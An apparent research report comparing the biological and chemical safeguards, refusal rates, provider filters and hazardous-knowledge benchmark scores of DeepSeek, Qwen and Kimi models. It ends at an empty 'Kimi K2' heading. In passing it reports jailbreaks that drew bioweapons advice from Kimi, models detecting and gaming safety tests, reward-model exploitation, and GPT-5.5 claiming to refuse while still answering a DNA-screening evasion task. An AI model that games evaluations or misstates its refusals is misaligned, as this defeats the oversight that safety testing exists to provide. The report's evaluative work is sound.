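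| Model | GPQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 |

The small differences in the middle of the table could be chance, but the rise of almost 18 points from R1 to V4 Pro is too large for that. GPQA is not a test of hazardous knowledge, and CAISI doesn't separate biology and chemistry from physics. Still, V4 Pro is better at science than R1 was, so the same refusal rate would now leave more risk.

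CAISI's first results on biological safeguards appeared in a report about another company's model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. The report describes a private set of sensitive biological questions. Language models graded whether each answer fully complied with the request, and CAISI counted how many of the expected keywords the answer contained. The set measures willingness and detail, but not correctness.

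GLM-5.2 answered these questions much more often than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. In its notes on the safeguards and security tests, CAISI lists the other Chinese models as V4 and K2.6, so both presumably answered more often than GLM-5.2. CAISI doesn't give the exact rates or the number of biological questions in its text. Its parallel set of cyber requests had only 30. If the biological set is about as small, a single answer would shift a model's rate by more than 3 percentage points, so a modest gap between V4 and K2.6 would mean little.

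CAISI's order agrees with BioTIER, where GLM 5.2 also refused dangerous prompts more often than V4 Pro or K2.6. The agreement is useful confirmation because CAISI's questions are private and a different team wrote them.

The comparison with US models is less even. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with their providers' filters on. It ran V4 from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no filter to V4 or K2.6, since anyone who hosts the weights can do without one. This is the right comparison for judging what a malicious user can obtain, but a poor guide to which developer trained its model more carefully, because some US refusals may have come from filters. CAISI warns that tests through DeepSeek's own API might give different results.

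One test did use that API. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the safety research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro at first refused every direct request it was sent about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing.

A month after that perfect score, V4 Pro refused only 19 percent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Both results came from plain requests. The gap is probably due to wording, since many BioTIER prompts are technical questions set in a research scenario, and V4 Pro may react mainly to open malice. Qwen3-Next showed a similar pattern in RefusalBench. If wording does explain the gap, an evaluator could get very different refusal rates for V4 Pro by choosing blunter or subtler requests.

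### Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot AI published the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyberattack. K3 was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

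The assessment doesn't show how much K3 knows about pathogens or toxic agents, how often it refuses to discuss them, or whether it refuses more often than K2.6. K3's willingness to attempt cyberattacks is a poor guide to how it handles biological questions, because GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's tasks in developing software attacks, yet answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models. UK AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were public, but that follow-up was also about cyberattacks.

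An audit by one researcher at Anzen Research is more informative about filters. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, sent the same requests to K3 in two ways. One used Moonshot AI's own hosted service, with its filter active. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter from Moonshot AI. The requests came from XSTest, a general set that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous:

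| How the auditor reached K3 | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's service, with filter | 98% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Official weights on another host, no Moonshot AI filter | 86.5% | 4.0% | 0.825 |

On these figures, the filter stopped some additional unsafe requests but also blocked most harmless ones. The model without it was much better at telling the two apart. The effect was even stronger on biology, where Moonshot AI's service returned empty replies to 93.1 percent of the WMDP questions. A tester who counted those replies as refusals would have concluded that the model was extremely cautious.

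The exact figures are uncertain. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot AI's service but not on the other host, so the filter was not the only difference. The difference in reasoning is unlikely to explain empty replies to nearly every question in an exam, but it could have affected the smaller gap on unsafe requests. The audit's list of runs also gives different XSTest percentages for K3, 44.2 for unsafe requests and 98 for safe ones, and the audit does not reconcile them with its main results. The large contrast in empty replies is more reliable than any single refusal rate. Because XSTest is not a biology test, the 86.5 percent does not measure how often K3 refuses dangerous biological requests.

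The contrast helps explain why K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of harmless protein-design prompts when Weidener and colleagues tested it. A Moonshot AI filter that blocks biology prompts with little regard for danger would produce that result. CAISI's test supports this explanation, because K2.6 without a filter apparently answered more sensitive questions than GLM-5.2 did. The K3 audit took place three months after RefusalBench, and the filter may have changed in between. Even so, a filter is now the best explanation for K2.6's refusals, and people who download the model probably won't see them.

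In September 2026, the news site bdnews24 reported that Kimi had given advice on bioweapons after researchers got past its safety limits (*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026). A single success shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or whether an earlier Kimi model would have taken longer to break.

### The missing tests of Qwen

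Alibaba has released more models than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI over this period, but outside evaluators have mostly used them as points of comparison. OpenAI included Qwen3 Thinking in its biology tests, and CAISI included Qwen3-Next in its censorship comparison. Neither reported how often a Qwen model refused biological or chemical requests. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7-Max have BioTIER scores, but no outside group seems to have examined either as closely as others examined K2.5.

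The nearest substitute is a general safety score from AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark that tests whether models decline requests in many areas of risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the results. The July 2025 Instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.79 out of 1, behind GPT-5 (0.93) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.90) but ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74). R1 scored 0.48.

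This suggests that at least one Qwen3 model had fairly good general safeguards. It is weak evidence about weapons, because the institute gives no separate score for biology or chemistry. The Instruct model also answers without reasoning first. In the Shanghai tests, Qwen3-32B refused far more with reasoning off than with it on, so the reasoning version of the same release might have scored considerably lower.

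There is even less outside evidence for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's closed flagship. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from HELM Safety, a second Stanford benchmark, and listed the model as not evaluated. HELM Safety includes HarmBench, so even a total score would have given some idea of how Qwen3-Max handled openly harmful requests. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap later because the model is closed.

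### Can these tests show change?

Most of these evaluations compare a single release with US models rather than with the developer's earlier releases. They can show that a model answered dangerous requests when it was tested, but not whether the developer had improved.

DeepSeek's refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous prompts rose from about 5 percent for V3.1 to about 19 percent for V4 Pro, but the gap with OpenAI's models widened because theirs rose more. OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused between 11 and 26 percent, at most 21 points more than V3.1. Its GPT-5 models refused between 47 and 73 percent, at least 28 points more than V4 Pro. Someone who read two separate reports, each comparing a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's models of the day, might therefore wrongly conclude that DeepSeek's safeguards had got worse.

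Newer models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluation group Neo Research found that K2.6 and V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. If a model refuses more when it suspects a test, a newer release could look safer than its predecessor, even on identical prompts, without being safer in ordinary use. How much this affects biological refusals is unknown. It may matter little for blunt requests, which a well-trained model should refuse whether or not it suspects a test.

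*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a post about Concordia AI's monitoring platform, argues that occasional outside evaluations don't track changes over time. Concordia AI has an interest in making that argument, but it is right about most of the tests so far. An evaluator could track changes by reusing its questions on successive releases. CAISI is well placed to do this because its biological questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, and because it already runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. It could ask the same questions of R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V4 Pro and every open-weight Kimi release since K2, without a filter affecting the answers.

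## Have hazardous-knowledge scores risen?

Scores have risen, but how much depends heavily on the test. By mid-2025, DeepSeek and Qwen models already scored far above human experts on the WMDP biology questions, and newer releases gained only a few points. On tests of laboratory troubleshooting, some newer releases scored about twice as high as older ones, mostly because they reason before they answer. Chemistry scores rose less consistently. For releases since mid-2025, including nearly all of Kimi's, the evidence comes mainly from tests of general ability.

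### DeepSeek and Qwen scores up to mid-2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory gave the same knowledge tests to several DeepSeek and Qwen releases for the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Besides WMDP, it used two benchmarks that are closer to laboratory work. BioLP-Bench has 800 laboratory procedures, each with a planted mistake that would make it fail, and the model has to find the mistake. LAB-Bench is a large set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. Its ProtocolQA questions are about fixing a procedure that has gone wrong, Cloning Scenarios has 33 hard problems about assembling DNA, and SeqQA covers DNA and protein sequences.

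These are the scores, in percent:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA | Cloning Scenarios | SeqQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5 | 43.3 | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 84.4 | 77.2 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 53.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 31.2 |
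| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.7 | 59.8 | 8.0 | 36.1 | 12.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.3 | 64.5 | 18.2 | 39.8 | 21.2 | 34.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.2 | 69.6 | 21.6 | 57.4 | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 77.0 | 54.7 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 78.6 | 61.8 | 12.2 | 52.8 | 21.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 82.9 | 60.3 | 15.4 | 46.3 | 21.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 83.4 | 67.2 | 18.9 | 63.0 | 24.2 | 39.9 |
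| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 69.9 | 14.9 | 54.6 | 18.2 | 38.2 |
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 71.8 | 45.1 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 79.4 | 37.0 | 69.4 | 15.2 | 40.0 |

The laboratory also ran three parts of LAB-Bench that require looking things up in papers and databases, but it gave the models no search tools, so little can be concluded from those scores. SeqQA was also designed for models with tools, so its scores are hard to compare with the expert figure.

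The expert baselines are rough. Each WMDP figure comes from only two specialists, who worked without reference material. A model that beats them has answered more exam questions from memory than they did, but that doesn't mean it would give better advice than a specialist who can look things up. The BioLP-Bench experts needed only a relevant bachelor's degree and some laboratory experience.

Scores from other testers aren't directly comparable with those in this table. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports a score of 84 percent for Qwen2.5-72B on the WMDP biology questions, while Shanghai AI Laboratory got 81.3 percent for the same model. That difference is larger than the one between the two DeepSeek releases. The expert baseline for ProtocolQA is 54 percent in OpenAI's tests of open-weight models and 79 percent here, because OpenAI asks for written answers instead of using multiple choice.

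### Most of the rise comes from reasoning

R1-0528 scored 29 points higher than V3-0324 on ProtocolQA and almost twice as high on BioLP-Bench. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they don't establish a trend over two months. The two models probably share most of their underlying knowledge, and R1-0528 reasons before answering while V3-0324 answers directly. The laboratory also capped the length of V3-0324's answers but not R1-0528's.

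The Qwen results allow a cleaner comparison because they include models of the same size with and without reasoning:

| Change at 32 billion parameters (points) | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer generation, no reasoning (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) | +2.2 | +0.5 | +7.4 | +10.2 |
| Newer generation, with reasoning (QwQ to Qwen3) | +1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | +5.6 |
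| Same Qwen3 model, reasoning switched on | +0.5 | +6.9 | +3.5 | +16.7 |

Of the eight changes between generations, only the 7.4-point rise on BioLP-Bench is clearly larger than chance would explain. ProtocolQA has only about 108 questions, so even a 10-point difference could be due to chance. No score rose convincingly between the two reasoning models.

Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's WMDP chemistry score by almost 7 points, even though the weights, and therefore the model's knowledge, stayed the same. So a hazardous-knowledge score partly measures how well a model uses what it knows. To someone seeking help, a model that can work out the answer is as useful as one that remembers it. But because a developer can raise these scores without adding more virology or chemistry to the training data, a rise across releases doesn't necessarily mean that newer models know more.

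### Why WMDP biology barely moves

R1-0528 scored 1.9 points higher than V3-0324 on WMDP biology. That gap is about 24 of 1,273 questions and could easily be due to chance.

The main reason is that scores have little room left to rise. All 21 model configurations in the Shanghai tests beat the expert baseline, and even Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 73.5 percent. The best, o4-mini, reached 87.7 percent. Some of the questions that models still miss probably concern obscure facts or have disputable answers, so a perfect score may not be achievable. The laboratory suggests that models may have saturated the test, meaning it can no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

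The multiple-choice format shrinks differences further. A model that knows the answers to 80 percent of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 85 percent, because about one guess in four is right. If it knew 90 percent of the answers, it would score about 92.5 percent, a gain of 7.5 points rather than 10.

The Virology Capabilities Test, by contrast, can magnify improvements because its scoring is all-or-nothing. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent of the time. If it improves to 90 percent per statement, its score rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent. That ten-point improvement adds 26 points here but only 7.5 on WMDP. A large jump on a hard test like this one can therefore come from a modest improvement, which a flat WMDP score could hide.

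The tests also cover different skills. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions miss the troubleshooting that laboratory work depends on, much of which people learn from colleagues instead of textbooks. The DeepSeek results fit this. R1-0528 scored 26 points above the experts on WMDP biology and had the highest ProtocolQA score of any model tested, only 2 points below the experts. But on BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the mistake without a list of options, it got barely half the experts' score.

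### Chemistry

Scores on chemical knowledge have changed less than scores on biological troubleshooting. In the Shanghai results, R1-0528 answered seven more of the 408 WMDP chemistry questions correctly than V3-0324, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off answered two more than Qwen2.5-32B. These gains fit the slight rise in WMDP chemistry scores that Concordia AI found across the field in the year to late 2025.

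A ceiling effect can't fully explain the lack of a clear rise in scores. Qwen's larger models scored between 60 and 70 percent on WMDP chemistry, well below the maximum. On a second test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and chemical safety, no model reached 48 percent. DeepSeek's score on that test went from 40.7 percent with V3-0324 to 44.9 percent with R1-0528, a difference within the margin of error.

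Chemical ability may have grown in ways these tests miss. None of the laboratory's chemistry tests resembles BioLP-Bench, so a model that became much better at diagnosing a failed reaction might not score higher. The slow rise in chemistry scores is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

DeepSeek's V3-0324 and R1-0528 scored 77 and 79 percent on WMDP chemistry, more than 30 points above the experts and ahead of every other model in the comparison except Gemini 2.5 Flash. On this measure, DeepSeek was about level with the leading US companies in mid-2025. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter models scored roughly 10 to 20 points lower than DeepSeek's models.

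### Releases since mid-2025

The Shanghai series stops with Qwen3 and R1-0528, but SecureBio's work covers the later period. SecureBio says its public dashboard includes more than three years of models from nine companies and has a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its biology tests into one number. The main results SecureBio reports are that leading models have passed human-expert baselines and that their abilities are still rising. The dashboard also avoids mixing results from different testers.

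The Virology Capabilities Test is SecureBio's best-known measure. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* notes that 57 virologists helped develop it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8 percent, which was about twice the experts' average, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

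In April 2026, SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on the virology test, more than any other model the group had tested, and outperformed every expert who took it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outperformed every expert. So no DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi release that SecureBio had tested by then had matched GPT-5.5's score or beaten all the experts. This sets only an upper limit on their scores, and a model could score well below GPT-5.5 and still beat most virologists, as o3 did a year earlier.

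Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives more detail on individual releases, though for general ability instead of biology. Its Capabilities Index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI lists these estimates, among others:

| Release | Date | Index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
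| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 144.9 | 139.8–159.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hosted version | February 2026 | 146.1 | 143.0–153.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max, preview | April 2026 | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
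| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2–154.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

Scores rose in all three families. Kimi gained 6 points in five months, and Qwen gained about 4 in nine months, nearly all of it after Qwen3.5. The ranges overlap, so the order of neighboring releases is uncertain. Biology scores would be expected to rise when general ability increased this much, particularly as reasoning accounted for most of the earlier gains in laboratory troubleshooting. DeepSeek's rising GPQA scores also suggest an improvement.

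A biology benchmark from the testing company Vals AI covers the newest releases but does not target hazardous knowledge. Kimi K3 failed 74 attempts, about as many as GPT-5.6 Sol with 78, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed 56 each. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash failed 87, compared with 96 for the July version of V4-Flash. If all the models had the same number of attempts, K3 is fairly close to the best closed models in ordinary biology, and DeepSeek's small model improved slightly. Refusals and filter blocks count as failures, so they may account for some of these differences.

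### The lag behind the best closed models

Epoch AI estimates that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Four months is probably a low estimate. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that it relies on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

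The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyberattack skills. Neither figure covers biology, where the evidence is mixed. The outside evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found dual-use ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were only about two months older. But R1-0528 scored less than half as high as the older o4-mini on BioLP-Bench.

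If open-weight models lag by four to eight months in biology, they would match GPT-5.5's April 2026 virology score between August and December 2026. This is an extrapolation, and testing K3 on the same questions could easily overturn it.

### How refusals distort knowledge scores

Since most knowledge tests mark a refusal as wrong, a model that refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right has this score:

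score = (1 − r) × a

If refusals count as wrong answers, a release that refuses 30 percent of the questions and answers 70 percent of the rest correctly scores 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). A successor with the same knowledge that refuses nothing scores 70 percent. The developer has weakened the model's refusals, but the result looks like a 21-point rise in dangerous knowledge. Conversely, a developer that adds safety training can appear to have removed knowledge that is still in the weights.

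Refusals complicated the results of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on especially worrying viruses. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent and refused almost no questions. GPT-5.4 did better on the questions it answered but refused 35 percent of the test. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 would need to get practically every remaining question right to match GPT-5.5. Scores therefore rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 when refusals count as wrong, but fall when they are excluded. OpenAI had also switched off its biological content filter for the GPT-5.5 assessment.

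SecureBio usually handles refusals by scoring only the questions that a model answers, which helps when refusals are rare. This works badly for Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90 percent of the pathogen test, because the few questions it answered may have been unusually easy or hard. Scoring every refusal as zero would understate the help GPT-5.5 gave on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, where it often wrote that it was refusing but then submitted a partly correct answer.

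Refusals probably made little difference to the DeepSeek and Qwen scores on WMDP biology. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning more than halved its refusals on the SciKnowEval biology questions but changed its WMDP biology score by only half a point. Llama 3.1 405B refused all of those SciKnowEval questions and still scored 85.1 percent on WMDP biology. WMDP questions look like exam questions, so the model itself seldom refuses them. If refusals affected knowledge scores, they should lower them, but R1-0528 refused more than V3-0324 and scored higher.

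Provider filters can distort scores more. Moonshot AI's service returned empty replies to most WMDP questions. If those had counted as wrong, Kimi K3 could not have scored above 7 percent, far below random guessing, regardless of its hazardous knowledge.

Counting refusals as wrong also distorts comparisons with US models on tests with openly dangerous questions. The Chinese releases have mostly refused less in biology, so they look closer to the US models in knowledge than they are. The score that counts refusals as wrong may still be more relevant for judging what a malicious user could get from each model.

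### What higher scores mean for laboratory work

The best evidence on whether such scores carry over to a laboratory is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells.

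The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

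The models available to participants included o3, which had outscored 94 percent of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model can therefore beat nearly all experts on a hard written test without enabling many beginners to do the work. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants lacked the background to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does.

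Too few people in either group finished the full sequence for the trial to rule out that AI helped. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group to finish, almost three times the actual share. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a weapon-maker, who would have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

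No one in the trial used a DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model, but Epoch AI's general scores allow a rough comparison. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 score about the same as o3, so they would probably have helped novices about as much as the trial's models did. The trial is a weaker guide to K2.6 and newer models, because K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, the strongest model participants had, and they had GPT-5 only for the last part of the study.

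The novice trial is also a poor guide to what trained people could do. A biologist can recognize a wrong sequence, ask a better follow-up question and carry out the steps by hand, which is where many of the novices got stuck. Machines may also remove some of the manual work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes OpenAI's o4-mini directing a laboratory robot while a human assistant supplied instructions and photographs. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's laboratory checks confirmed that AI-generated procedures work in practice. Higher troubleshooting scores are therefore more worrying than the novice trial suggests when the user has training or equipment.

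## What safety training do the developers describe?

DeepSeek has described how it trained R1 (2025) to handle harmful requests, and Moonshot AI has done the same for Kimi K2 (2025). Neither company describes training aimed specifically at biological or chemical weapons or gives a separate refusal rate for them. Alibaba has published a family of filter models whose rules cover weapons in general.

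| Document | Safety measure described | Biology or chemistry named? |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, revised version | Safety training, and a filter on the hosted service | One filter rule mentions "controlled biochemicals" |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Separate filter models | Weapons in general, under "Violent" |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Safety training and a safety test | As one test category, with no result of its own |
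| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | None in its account of later training | No safety test among its main results |

These documents explain little about the higher refusal rates in BioTIER, which came with later releases (V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 and K2.6).

### R1's safety training

DeepSeek published the first version of its R1 paper in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* contains a long safety report that can't have been in the January version, because it includes benchmark results that DeepSeek collected in April.

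R1 received safety training, according to the revised paper. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labeled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. It used them to train a safety reward model, a program that scores how safe a response is. This program scored R1's responses to safety prompts during R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices answering and learns from its scores. The scores covered R1's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

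This part of the training was probably short. The last stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the reward models only in the final 400 because it found that longer use could teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring. If each step used 32 questions, as in an earlier stage, the 400 steps covered about 12,800 questions, some of them about mathematics, code or ordinary helpfulness. The 106,000 labeled responses were used to train a reward model, not R1 itself.

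A short safety stage would fit the explanation that DeepSeek did less safety training on R1 than on V3. But without a matching figure for V3, it remains possible that long reasoning weakened R1's refusals.

DeepSeek also released smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, so they did not go through this safety stage.

The description of the safety reward model doesn't mention biology or chemistry. In its ethics statement, DeepSeek gives a plan for making explosives as an example of dangerous content, and concedes that R1's reasoning can make such plans more practical. The company's internal safety test has 28 categories. The description of the illegal behavior group mentions terrorism and drug manufacturing, but not biological or chemical weapons.

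### DeepSeek's risk-control system

The revised paper also describes a filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk-control system, around its official service. It works in four steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, along with a set of review instructions.
3. V3 checks the answer against 11 safety standards and lists the numbers of any that the answer breaks.
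4. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

One of the 11 standards prohibits advice on making dangerous items such as weapons, ammunition, drugs and "controlled biochemicals". Under V3's instructions, a disclaimer doesn't excuse unsafe content.

V3's keyword step sends an exchange for review only if the user's message contains a listed word, so a technical question, such as one about growing a virus, would not be reviewed if it contained none of those words. Without seeing the list, outsiders can't tell whether it includes the names of pathogens and toxic agents.

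The review also happens after R1 has written its answer, so someone running the downloaded weights would see the answers that DeepSeek's service retracts. DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar system.

DeepSeek tested both models with and without the filter. GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
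| HarmBench, safety score (higher is safer) | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Internal test, unsafe answers (%) | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Internal test, illegal behavior only, unsafe answers (%) | 28.9 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 3.2 |
| Internal test, rejections (%) | 5.6 | 27.3 | 8.1 | 25.4 |
| Internal test with jailbreaks, unsafe answers (%) | 85.9 | 4.3 | 36.4 | 2.3 |

(The internal test has 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. "Rejections" are bare refusals and filter blocks. DeepSeek counts an answer that explains the risk and gives safe advice as safe, not as a rejection.)

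DeepSeek's own figures support the outside criticism of R1's weights. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more often than any other model in the internal test, and jailbreaks worked on it far more often than on V3. With the filter, its rate of unsafe answers was slightly lower than o1's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The filter raised R1's rejection rate from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. All the questions were about sensitive subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless questions. The later audit of Kimi K3 found that a provider filter can block most harmless questions.

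DeepSeek's summary of these results is too favorable in places. DeepSeek concludes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal behavior, which is true only with the filter on. Without it, illegal behavior was the second worst of R1's four groups. DeepSeek also reports that R1 averages 95.0 on six public safety benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it, but both averages use the same scores for every benchmark except HarmBench. If any of those five shared scores came from the filtered service, 85.9 overstates how safe the weights are.

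Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench when grading included its written reasoning and 58.0 when grading covered only the final answer. So for roughly a quarter of the requests, the harmful material was apparently only in the reasoning. Users of the weights can read the reasoning, so 35.0 is the more relevant figure.

None of these results is specific to biological or chemical weapons. The revised paper also covers only R1 and V3, so it can't explain BioTIER's results for V3.1 and V4 Pro. The press has reported that DeepSeek tests its models internally for "frontier risks", meaning severe dangers from the most capable models. Those tests could cover biological weapons, but even thorough testing wouldn't show whether DeepSeek trained its newer models to refuse more.

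### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models classify text as safe or harmful. To use them with Qwen3, a chat model, someone has to install them separately. They come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes two versions.

The generative version labels a user's request or a model's response as safe, unsafe or controversial and identifies the type of harm. For a response, it also reports whether the model refused. The stream version checks an answer as the chat model writes it, reassessing the whole text after each token (a word or part of a word). A company using it could cut off a dangerous answer partway through, whereas DeepSeek's system reviews an answer only once it is complete.

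Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a "Violent" category that covers detailed instructions or advice on committing violence, including how to make, acquire or use weapons. A request for help with a biological weapon should fall there, along with requests about guns and bombs, so the category label can't show how well the filter handles biology in particular. Illegal drug production is in a separate category, so Qwen3Guard, unlike HarmBench, doesn't group drugs with chemical weapons.

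The definition fits openly malicious requests better than dual-use ones. For instance, a question about how a dangerous virus infects cells doesn't ask for help with violence, even if a weapon-maker could use the answer. Qwen3Guard may label the question "controversial", which means its harmfulness depends on the context or application.

Each company that uses Qwen3Guard decides how to handle content the filter labels controversial. Suppose it labels 20 of 100 biological requests unsafe and 30 controversial. A company that blocks both categories would block 50 requests, while one that blocks only unsafe content would block 20, even if both run the same chat model and filter. A test of a hosted Qwen model would need to record how the host treats controversial content.

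Qwen3Guard provides little evidence about what the Qwen models themselves learned to refuse. It is also unclear whether Qwen Cloud's automatic screening uses Qwen3Guard.

### Kimi K2

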